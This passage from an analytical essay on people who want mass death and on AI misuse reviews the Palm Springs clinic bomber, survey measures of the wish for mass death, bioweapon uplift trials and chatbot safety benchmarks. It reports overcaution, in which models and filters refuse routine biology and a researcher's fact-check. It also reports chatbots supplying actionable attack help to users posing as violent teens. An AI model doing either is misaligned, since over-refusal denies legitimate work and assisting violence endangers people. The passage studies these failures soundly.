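The moderator of three antinatalist and vegan forums on Reddit, including r/antinatalism, called the bombing "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting". The moderator also described the forums' philosophy as explicitly non-violent, said decisions about having children were up to each individual, and hoped the clinic would rebuild. Inmendham, whom Bartkus had named in his recording, called the attack stupid and pointless and said he was against protesters, let alone terrorists.

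Reddit banned r/Efilism, which had about 12,000 members. Gizmodo says that the forum advocated violence, but Pozzoli notes that it had rules against violent speech, perhaps partly to satisfy Reddit. Both may be true, since forums don't always enforce their rules. Pozzoli also found that several prominent efilist influencers had justified violence, played it down or directly called for it, often against pregnant women. Inmendham's condemnation therefore doesn't represent every efilist's view.

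Still, if Bartkus and Park had both been members of r/Efilism, they would have been only 1 in 6,000 of its members. The ban may have removed some incitement, but it also fits Bartkus's recorded complaint that social media companies were censoring people who shared his views.

### Two analyses of the bomber

Pozzoli and Baumgartner classify Bartkus differently. Pozzoli thinks he used "promortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably but was clearly an efilist, because he wanted all life to end. Baumgartner accepts Bartkus's description of himself as a promortalist and places him within nihilistic violent extremism.

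Their larger disagreement is about the ideology's role in the attack. Baumgartner sees it as Bartkus's reason to attack, because it turned a critique of having children into a supposed moral duty to end suffering through violence. Pozzoli puts more weight on publicity. Bartkus knew that hardly anyone had heard of efilism, so he had to persuade an imagined audience that the ideas were serious and that he was a real terrorist. He built a website that included questions and answers, as the 2019 Christchurch attacker's manifesto had, and tried to livestream the explosion. He also listed transcripts attributed to the Sandy Hook school shooter among his texts, which gave efilism a violent predecessor it had lacked.

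Pozzoli's account explains more of the evidence, especially why Bartkus put so much effort into seeking an audience. Baumgartner's account is in tension with a view he reports from the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who says efilism is not nihilistic because efilists believe in a moral duty to end suffering and nihilists recognise no such duties. Benatar adds that Bartkus rejected nihilism in his manifesto. The nihilist label may still describe the online culture Bartkus borrowed from, but it describes his own beliefs poorly.

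Neither account explains why he attacked when so many others with the same reading list did not.

### What a chatbot company could have seen

The language of these views is old and widely shared. In *Oedipus at Colonus*, Sophocles has the chorus say it is best never to be born and next best to return quickly to where one came from. Sullivan-Bissett took her title from those lines. In a summary of their book for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) ask how to bring about a world without suffering and mention "thirteen solutions". A filter could mistake the passage for a plan. Students paste such passages into chatbots when writing essays. Grieving and suicidal people may say they wish they had never been born.

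Bartkus differed from these people in what he did. He acquired materials, tested them and chose a target.

| Sign | Who could have noticed | What a chatbot company could have seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that life should end | Forum members, and readers of his website | Only what he told the chatbot |
| Acquiring chemicals | Sellers, carriers and people in the house | Nothing, unless he mentioned it |
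| Testing explosives | His family, and viewers of a YouTube account linked to him | Nothing, unless he mentioned it |
| Choosing the clinic | Anyone he told | Nothing, unless he mentioned it |
| Questions about explosives | The chatbot company | The questions themselves |

Ding and colleagues report that his family knew about the experiments but raised no concerns with officials. The FBI said it had not been aware of him, according to CBS News (2025). The chatbot company may therefore have had one of the earlier warnings, if the application ran on its servers and kept the conversation. Its chatbot could have refused to answer, but he had other sources, so a refusal might not have stopped him.

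Working out that he was dangerous would have been much harder, because miners, farmers, chemistry students and thriller writers also ask about explosives. Whether such questions justify a referral to the police depends on each company's rules.

A company might do better by looking for users who show two signs at once. Suppose that, of a billion users, 1 in 10,000 argues that all life should end and 1 in 10,000 asks how to make explosives. Each sign alone picks out 100,000 people. If the two are unrelated, only about 10 users will show both, and staff could review those 10 carefully. The signs are probably related, because a novelist with an efilist villain or a researcher studying Palm Springs would show both, so the number would be larger than 10, though perhaps still small enough to review. The method also works only if the user brings both subjects to the same company. Bartkus argued about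 efilism on Reddit and on his own website, and prosecutors have not said that he mentioned it to the chatbot.

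## Surveys and incident databases on how many such people there are

Researchers can estimate how many people want everyone dead by surveying large samples or by counting people who have attempted attacks. In surveys, several percent of respondents agree with statements that sound like a wish for mass death, but only a handful of known attackers seem to have had such a wish.

### The Need for Chaos scale

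The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux wrote a questionnaire to measure what they call the "Need for Chaos", a desire to destroy the established order and begin again. They think it arises in people who crave status and feel shut out of it. For *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues surveyed 12,250 people in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019. Respondents rated seven of the questionnaire's statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

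One statement begins "I fantasize about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity" and adds that a small group could then start again. Another is "I think society should be burned to the ground". The rest cover enjoying disasters abroad, wanting to destroy beautiful things, needing chaos to avoid boredom, and wanting to tear down or burn institutions. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers.

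| Group | Typical answers | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low Chaos | Disagree with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | Lean towards tearing down institutions, but do not enjoy destruction | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | Near the middle on every statement | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | About 6 out of 7 on every statement | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

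Five per cent of American adults is about 13 million people. The High Chaos group's average for the statement about most of humanity was 6.09 out of 7. The statement describes a fantasy about a natural disaster that some people survive, so agreeing with it would not amount to omnicidal intent even if they all meant it. The fantasy is closer to what Aum's members expected than to the extinction the Gaia Liberation Front wanted.

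Later surveys give broadly similar results. *A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) reports that fewer than 20 per cent of 1,600 Americans agreed with each of four statements from the scale, including the one about most of humanity. Scores were highest among people under 40, people with less education and those who paid least attention to politics. An online forum post, *Forces of Chaos*, gives a higher figure from the early research, in which 24 per cent agreed that society should be burned to the ground.

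The numbers also vary between pollsters. One statement on the scale is that, when thinking about political and social institutions, "I cannot help thinking 'just let them all burn.'" In a national poll reported in MPR News' *Poll* (2024), 21 per cent of American adults agreed, including 5 per cent who agreed strongly. A few months later, Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* (2025) found that 29 per cent agreed with an almost identical statement, including 7 per cent who agreed strongly. Someone who is only frustrated with Congress could agree with this statement.

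High scorers also give more hostile answers to other questions. Arceneaux and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to join an illegal protest in the next few years. After adjusting for age, education, personality and politics, the High Chaos group scored higher than the Low Chaos group by 2.8 points in the United States and 0.9 in Britain. Young and Arceneaux report that high scorers are more supportive of political violence and more willing to share hostile information they know to be false. A later study, described in PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories*, could not establish cause and effect, and its researchers thought the role of chaos in such sharing might be "more nuanced" than earlier work suggested.

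*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) tested a translation of the scale on 817 people. High scores correlated with psychopathy, a willingness to use illegal and violent means in politics, and a tendency to justify political violence. But the original seven statements seemed to measure two things, enjoyment of destruction and a wish to rebuild. The two were strongly related, but someone who mainly enjoys destruction can still get the same total score as someone who mainly wants to rebuild.

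All these links are between one set of survey answers and another. They don't show what anybody went on to do.

### Signs of careless answering

Some of the answers in the four-country survey look careless. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the Medium Chaos group included people who also tended to pick the midpoint on other scales, and who in Britain and the United States admitted to not taking surveys seriously. The researchers mostly set this group aside. Yet in Britain, its members rated their likelihood of joining an illegal protest 0.93 points higher than the Low Chaos group did, almost the same as the 0.92-point difference between the High and Low Chaos groups.

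Careless answers alone can produce a link like this. Most people presumably put their chance of joining an illegal protest near zero, and most strongly disagree with the chaos statements. Anyone who answers at random will therefore tend to score higher than most people on both.

The American High Chaos group also agreed more strongly than the Low Chaos group that the death penalty is never justified, by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. This is odd for people who supposedly dream of most of humanity dying. Perhaps they don't trust the state with the power to kill, but some of them may tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Agreement with any of the seven statements counts towards chaos, so a person who ticks "strongly agree" for every one ends up in the High Chaos group.

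Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux later added two statements in favour of order to address this problem. In German, those two statements seemed to measure something separate, a lack of desire for order, so they may not be a reliable check. Bertrams and Krispenz report that when people took the English versions again, between five and a half weeks and ten months later, their two scores correlated at about 0.7. Random answers would not produce that correlation, but a consistent habit of agreeing with statements might.

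Sean Westwood and colleagues found in 2022 that reported support for political violence shrinks when researchers make their questions specific. "Violence" can mean anything from a shove to a murder, and people who say they support it may be thinking of a shove. "Burned to the ground" is vaguer still, since hardly anyone who says it about society means it literally.

### Asking about extinction directly

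*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. The only other answer was "not bad", which covers indifference as well as approval. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) separated indifference from approval by offering three answers about extinction within the next 100 years.

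| Sample | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, first survey | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, second survey | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

About 42 people in all answered "good". Most participants had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering, but the question did not specify one. A supporter of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement could answer "good" while rejecting all violence. Thinking an outcome would be good is also very different from being willing to cause it.

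Schubert and colleagues also asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. In a British group of 257, about 17 per cent did not put them in the expected order, with no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. Some of them may have thought that the survivors of the middle outcome would be worse off than the dead, so the result does not show that 17 per cent prefer extinction. When the researchers asked a similar group about zebras, 10 per cent still departed from the expected order. Hardly anyone is hostile to zebras, so many of that 10 per cent probably misread the question or didn't care about the answer.

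A newer poll, YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), is less relevant than it looks. YouGov asked Americans to imagine everyone in the world pressing a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Red was chosen by 19 per cent, but pressing it guarantees survival, so the choice shows caution or distrust of others, not a wish for anyone to die. YouGov gave the same puzzle to another group with purple in place of red and yellow in place of blue, and 24 per cent chose purple. With about 550 people in each group, the five-point difference could be chance. Whatever its cause, a difference of that size is far larger than the share of omnicidal people a survey would be trying to measure.

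None of these surveys includes a question about whether respondents would end humanity if they could. A pollster could easily ask a large sample Torres's button question, but would have trouble interpreting the answers.

### What 2 per cent of careless answers does

Suppose a pollster asks a million people whether they would press a button that killed everyone, and 2 per cent say yes carelessly or as a joke. The table shows the survey result for different numbers of people who really would press it.

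| True rate | Sincere yeses | Careless or joking yeses | Poll result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 20,000 | 2.0000% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 20,000 | 2.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 2.0010% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.0100% |

In practice, the number of careless answers could differ from 20,000 by as much as 270 or so through chance alone. That is more than the 100 sincere yeses in the last row, so the pollster could not tell a world with no such people from one where they are 1 in 10,000.

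If the true rate is 1 in a million, then in every million people 999,999 could wrongly say yes and only one could wrongly say no, so mistakes do not cancel out. Mistakes distort the result much less for a common opinion, such as support for a large political party, because many people could err in each direction.

Asking more questions removes some of the careless answers. If the 20,000 are answering at random, each extra yes-or-no question halves the number who have chosen the murderous option every time, and after 15 more questions fewer than one would be left on average. Jokers are harder to remove, because someone who finds it funny to play a supervillain can do so for all 16 questions. If 1 in 100 of the 20,000 did that, there would still be 200 jokers for each sincere person.

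Even if everyone answered honestly, a pollster would need about 3 million interviews without a single yes to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in a million.

Asking the 42 people who called extinction good what they had in mind might reveal more than another thousand questionnaires. *Support for Violence in the U.S* (2025) describes a similar effort on political violence, which used an AI platform to interview 502 Americans as a preliminary reassessment of an earlier poll. Interviews can clear up misunderstandings, but someone planning an attack would have a strong reason to lie.

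### Counting attacks

Incident databases record what people did, so they avoid the insincere answers that surveys can get. But their totals depend heavily on what the compilers decide to count.

*A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) reports that private organisations tallied 76 alleged chemical incidents involving ISIS up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. The tally did not specify the chemical in 31 cases. Only 17 involved mustard agent, and international investigators verified just a handful of those. Many of the reports came from the Syrian government or from ISIS itself, and both had reasons to exaggerate. Reported casualties were very low, with no reported deaths. A database that required verification might include fewer than ten of the 76 incidents.

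Leitenberg's review covers roughly 25 years of attempts to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by people who were not acting for a state. Apart from Aum, whose attacks he also discusses, these are the main cases:

| Who | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan | Its biological weapons effort achieved nothing |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Five people died |
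| Insurgents in Iraq, from 2004 | Chemicals added little to the effect of their bombs |
| The al-Abud network, Iraq, 2003–04 | A complete failure |
| ISIS, from 2014 | Few casualties and no reported deaths |

In the review, Leitenberg attributes a vision of Armageddon only to Aum's leader. ISIS also has an end-times doctrine, but it used chemicals in combat, partly to hold territory. About one in six of the groups and attackers therefore had an apocalyptic motive. Aum accounts for a very small share of the incidents, which include 76 alleged ISIS incidents, but probably for most of the deaths that the chemical and biological agents themselves caused. Leitenberg picked these cases for discussion, so none of the three shares can represent all such attacks worldwide.

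He complains that few analysts mention the anthrax letters when they talk about terrorists. In his account, the sender was a highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefence laboratory, with better skills and access than any group in the table. The sender mailed small quantities of anthrax to politicians and journalists. A count of terrorist organisations would leave out this person, the most capable attacker of the period, though they apparently weren't trying to kill everyone.

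Any such record also misses undiscovered plots and people who gave up early. A database limited to these four kinds of weapon would leave out Bartkus, because he used a conventional bomb.

### Forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism

After Aum and the anthrax letters, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years, but no such attack had happened by 2018. Leitenberg singles out the political scientist Graham Allison. He also criticises Senator Richard Lugar and Gary Ackerman, who later co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, for publishing surveys of what supposedly informed people expected.

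Leitenberg is equally critical of official planning. He says the American exercises of 1998 to 2005, which imagined smallpox and plague attacks, ranged from highly exaggerated to "hysterical". He makes the same criticism of scenarios that Richard Danzig, who later led the study of Aum, proposed to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Government modellers ran millions of variations on how an attack might unfold, but they assumed the attackers already had a high-quality weapon and did not discuss who could have made or obtained it. About ten years before the review, two American officials told Leitenberg privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. He was sceptical, and no such groups had appeared by 2018.

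He was hardly neutral, having argued in books in 2004 and 2005 that officials were exaggerating the threat, but events up to 2018 were consistent with his view.

If the chance of a mass-casualty attack is the same every year, the 17 years without one from 2001 to 2018 rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only annual chances above about 16 per cent. If the risk were 50 per cent over ten years, there would still be a 31 per cent chance of 17 years without an attack. At 1 per cent a year, the higher of the Centre for the Governance of AI's two estimates for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, that chance would be 84 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that an attack was certain, but hardly any evidence against forecasts that gave it a small chance.

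In 2018, Leitenberg judged the threat from all four kinds of weapon to be very low, and he did not expect terrorists to produce novel biological agents. But he was writing before AI models could help much, so the record is a weaker guide to the next ten years.

### A ceiling and a floor

Surveys put an upper limit on how many people want everyone dead. If about 5 per cent of American adults give the most destructive answers, and many of those are careless, joking or speaking loosely, the share who sincerely want everyone dead is very probably far lower. Some people who do want it will refuse to take part or will hide it, but there would have to be extraordinarily many of them to bring the true share above 5 per cent.

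Incident databases give a minimum for the number of people who have acted, if the entries are verified and the motive is known. Suppose a thorough search found 26 living Americans who had attacked somebody, or prepared to, because they wanted humanity to end. That figure is invented and probably too high, but it would be only about 1 adult in 10 million, and the survey figure is 500,000 times larger.

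Part of that gap is survey error, and part may be that some people who wish everyone dead would not act on it, but nobody yet knows how much each explains. Bostrom's guess that more than 1 person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual falls well between the two limits, but so would a guess a thousand times higher.

The range is too wide for an AI company to base plans on. Among the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, the low end would mean about 90 people and the high end 45 million.

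## Controlled tests of what models give and whether filters can read intent

AI companies can measure how much their models would help someone who wants everyone dead, even if they can't tell how many of their users do. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that extremists have historically lacked the capability for mass-casualty attacks more than the motivation. Keeping dangerous people away from AI models could save a great many lives if the models supply that capability, but access controls mostly inconvenience scientists if the models add nothing to what a search engine offers.

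### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same work, one with AI models and the internet and the other with the internet alone. In the early trials the groups did about equally well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which could have been due to chance, and an exercise by the think tank RAND in which AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. The models in both studies are now about three years old.

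Newer models made much more difference to written work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who could use Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than people who had only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because writing a plan requires no materials or practical skill.

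*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They were given exam-style questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts using the internet but no AI had answered four of the same question sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were apparently making poor use of them.

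A ratio like 4.16 can hide a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the trial, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. That is a fair criticism of the headline figure, though the questions were very hard and specialists had also failed to answer some of them.

In a real laboratory the advantage nearly disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 beginners access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The models ran without safety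 classifiers, so those filters can't explain the result.

| Trial | Participants | Work | People with AI, compared with people who had only the internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | Basic laboratory tasks | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Number not stated | Written plans | Much higher scores, fewer critical failures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
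| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

The Active Site trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Even if AI had tripled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have failed to detect this about a quarter of the time. Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

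The more detailed measures suggest a slight benefit from AI. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers also calculated a pooled estimate, which was that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

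Some of the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory must come from practical skill, because people who can copy an answer from a screen still have to do the bench work by hand. But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's conversations and notebooks, focusing on one step that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 56 people in the AI group whom the original study counted as getting this step right, 12 (21 per cent) succeeded at the laboratory work that followed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable approach was 41 per cent (12 of 29).

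Practical skill was therefore probably less of a barrier than the trial first suggested. The 41 per cent may still overstate how well beginners in general would do, since people who got the computer step right despite bad advice were perhaps better at everything else too. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, which seems likely, but nobody appears to have published one yet.

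The age of the models limits all this evidence. The newest model in any of these four trials came out in August 2025, about 16 months ago, and most participants mainly used older ones. Given the uplift that Anthropic later found with Fable 5, the weak laboratory result is a poor guide to what current models can do. But a better trial would take time. Active Site's took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months later. One of the trial's authors says, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

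The laboratory trials also leave out the people who would worry a biosecurity expert most. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A trained biologist starts with skills the beginners lacked, and may be quicker to spot when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that uplift may depend on a user's expertise. Companies have tested trained biologists on written work, but there seems to be no published trial of what AI adds to their work in a laboratory. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so finishing the core tasks falls far short of producing a weapon.

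That omission matters because a trained virologist ran Aum's biological programme and, by Leitenberg's account, the anthrax letters came from a skilled researcher. AI might help such experts less because they already know so much, or more because they can act on good advice. A trial of them would be harder to run safely and to publish.

### Ten chatbots and an openly violent user

People planning ordinary violence, such as a school attack, often don't need specialist knowledge, but a chatbot can still be dangerous simply by treating the plan as normal. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online harm, and CNN published tests of how chatbots respond to such users.

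Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports an analysis of 720 responses from ten popular chatbots, which were tested on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. They gave clues to their motives, such as racist remarks or slang from misogynist forums, then asked about weapons and places.

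The researchers counted a response as assistance if it contained information the user could act on. By that standard, eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026) reports that Claude refused 68 per cent of requests and Snapchat's My AI 54 per cent.

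Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude was also the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the user, doing so in 76 per cent of responses. A response counted as discouragement only if it recognised the violent intent, warned about the consequences and urged the user to stop. Claude discouraged users more often than it refused them, so at least 8 per cent of its responses must have urged the user to stop without refusing the request. Some chatbots urged the user to stop and then supplied the information.

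Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the 720 responses were split evenly, each chatbot gave 72. With samples that small, Claude's lead over My AI in refusals could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and Perplexity is too large for that.

A more serious limitation is that the test had no innocent users, such as a worried parent or a crime novelist asking the same questions. A chatbot that refused every request would therefore have scored perfectly on refusals. The test measured how often chatbots miss a fairly obvious threat, not how often they would mistake a harmless person for one. The test also didn't measure whether the information went beyond what a web search would find, so a response counted as "assisted" did not necessarily provide uplift. For example, a map of a school campus counted as assistance, though an ordinary visitor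 might want one too.

If a chatbot helps somebody who has just hinted at planning a massacre, it will very likely help somebody who asks the same question without the hint. But a refusal in the test may not predict a refusal for a user who hides their intentions, because Claude could refuse only after detecting a warning sign, and such a user gives none. For attackers who hide everything, the test's refusal rate is therefore closer to a maximum than an average.

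Tests of openly stated intent are still useful, because more than half of the attackers in the FBI study had told somebody what they intended. Security Management describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. A manifesto states intent fairly clearly, so if a chatbot can't recognise one, its developer could fix that without having to infer hidden intent. But the testers wrote what they thought an attacker would write, and real attackers may be vaguer or spread their hints over several months.

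None of the scenarios described in these reports involves a user who wants everyone dead. It is hard to guess how well the chatbots would have handled one, since such a user might sound more like a philosopher than someone dangerous.

### Refusals that follow the wording

Biology offers a cleaner test, because researchers can decide in advance which requests are hazardous. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), the companies American Wetware and LatchBio gave AI agents two kinds of task. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like real research but conceal a biological hazard. A routine task might involve the kind of work that leads to an antivenom, and would name a toxin. The experts avoided obvious warning words in the hazardous tasks.

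The researchers tested 16 pairs of an AI model and the agent software that runs it. Each pair attempted every task three times. The pairs refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so a refusal on this set of tasks usually meant that the work was legitimate.

The benchmark's design partly explains this seemingly absurd result, because the experts deliberately chose innocent tasks that sound alarming and hazardous tasks that sound innocent. A random day's work in a biology department would trigger fewer refusals, and a person who openly asked for something dangerous would trigger more. The benchmark still shows that the safeguards responded mainly to the surface wording of a request and often missed hazards in the underlying biology.

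Wintermute and colleagues partly infer this from a strong correlation between the two refusal rates (0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match). Pairs that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones. This is limited evidence, because strict companies would refuse more of everything even if their filters understood biology perfectly. It is more convincing that most refusals came from the company's separate filter, not from the model after it had worked on the problem. In one case, the filter blocked 40 per cent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent.

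A company may accept this tradeoff deliberately, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The tradeoff hinders people like Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who helped create the benchmark. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, he describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". He and his colleagues have an interest in looser filters, though they also want filters that catch more hazards.

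### A high refusal rate is not good judgement

A second benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), helps separate strictness from accuracy. It contains 47 sets of three requests about protein design. The task is the same within each set, but the protein comes from a harmless human source (benign), a risky microbe (borderline), or a toxin or other closely regulated agent (dual-use). The researchers put all 141 requests to 19 models in May 2026, five times each.

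The models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of requests. A third of the requests were benign, so the strictest model must have refused more than 80 per cent of the benign ones. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 requests that any careful model should turn down.

To measure judgement, they used a statistic called Youden's *J*. It amounts to

*J* = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

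A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 0.8 if it refuses 90 per cent of the risky requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions of Opus but was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which suggests that the main change was more refusals of harmless requests.

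Counting refusals also misses responses that hedge and then help anyway. Half of the 18 leading models tended to respond this way to dual-use requests, and some chatbots did much the same in the CCDH test. When Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions that accompany a request, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for three models from other companies. Changes that large suggest that those three models' refusals were not based on the risk of the biology itself.

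A model could get a perfect *J* without being able to recognise a dangerous person. A legitimate scientist might make any of the 141 requests, including those about toxins, because people who design treatments have to study what they treat. A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign one would score 1, but it would also refuse every honest toxicologist who made a dual-use request. *RefusalBench* keeps the task the same and changes the subject. To test whether a model can read intent, researchers would have to keep both the same and change only the reason for asking.

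### Fiction, history and scholarship

Most people who write about mass death are not biologists, and there is much less evidence on how models treat them. Weidener and colleagues summarise two older general benchmarks. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. It showed that models refuse plainly harmless requests because of words like "kill". OR-Bench tested 32 models with a set of 80,000 requests and found that the safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

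One of XSTest's ten categories covers historical events, with 25 short questions. A model that answers them all might still refuse to help a historian read a perpetrator's diary. There seems to be no comparable benchmark for fiction. Complaints from novelists show that mistakes happen, but not how often.

In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes asking AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity research. The review discusses dual-use technology and the testing of safeguards, and nearly every model he tried eventually refused. He gave up and checked it by rereading. He was writing about how to prevent the misuse of AI, so the safeguards hindered research meant to improve them, though the loss was small.

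Fiction is a useful test case because it separates deciding whether to answer a request from judging the user, which companies can easily confuse. A villain's speech about why humanity deserves to die contains nothing anyone could use as a weapon, so a company can let the model write it without working out whether the user agrees with the villain. If a novelist wants a working recipe for a weapon to make the scene convincing, the company can refuse without doubting that she is a novelist, because the recipe would work just as well outside the novel.

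The other decision is whether the writer is dangerous, and the fictional frame matters a great deal to it. An honest novelist and a person rehearsing a massacre may both say they are writing a story, and the speech may be identical. A company that treats the frame as proof of innocence will miss the person rehearsing a massacre, but if it treats the frame as an excuse, it will suspect the novelist and a very large number of others.

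A proper test would need writing from people whose later conduct is known. Harmless writers are easy to find, but researchers would need to test about 30,000 of them without a single false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000. Even at that error rate, the model could wrongly flag up to 100,000 people among a billion users.

Dangerous writers are harder to find for these tests than harmless ones. If researchers gathered the chat logs of 20 people who went on to attack somebody, and a model flagged 18 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Few of the 20, if any, would have wanted everyone dead. Published manifestos may be a poor substitute, because models have probably seen many of them in training and could recognise the text without judging it. Actors could write new ones, but then the test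 would measure how well a model spots an actor's idea of a killer, which is also the weakness of the CCDH test.

### Asking a model to judge

The closest thing to a published test of such judgement is a separate part of the study by Wintermute and colleagues. They told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to accept or refuse it and explain why. An agent got credit for refusing a hazardous task only if it named a risk that a human reviewer had also identified.

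GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13 per cent when simply asked to do them. This modest gain still left more than four in five hazardous tasks without a correct refusal. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, because the companies' filters blocked so many tasks that the models judged only a small sample. They still expect developers to move from screening words towards letting agents reason about the biology.

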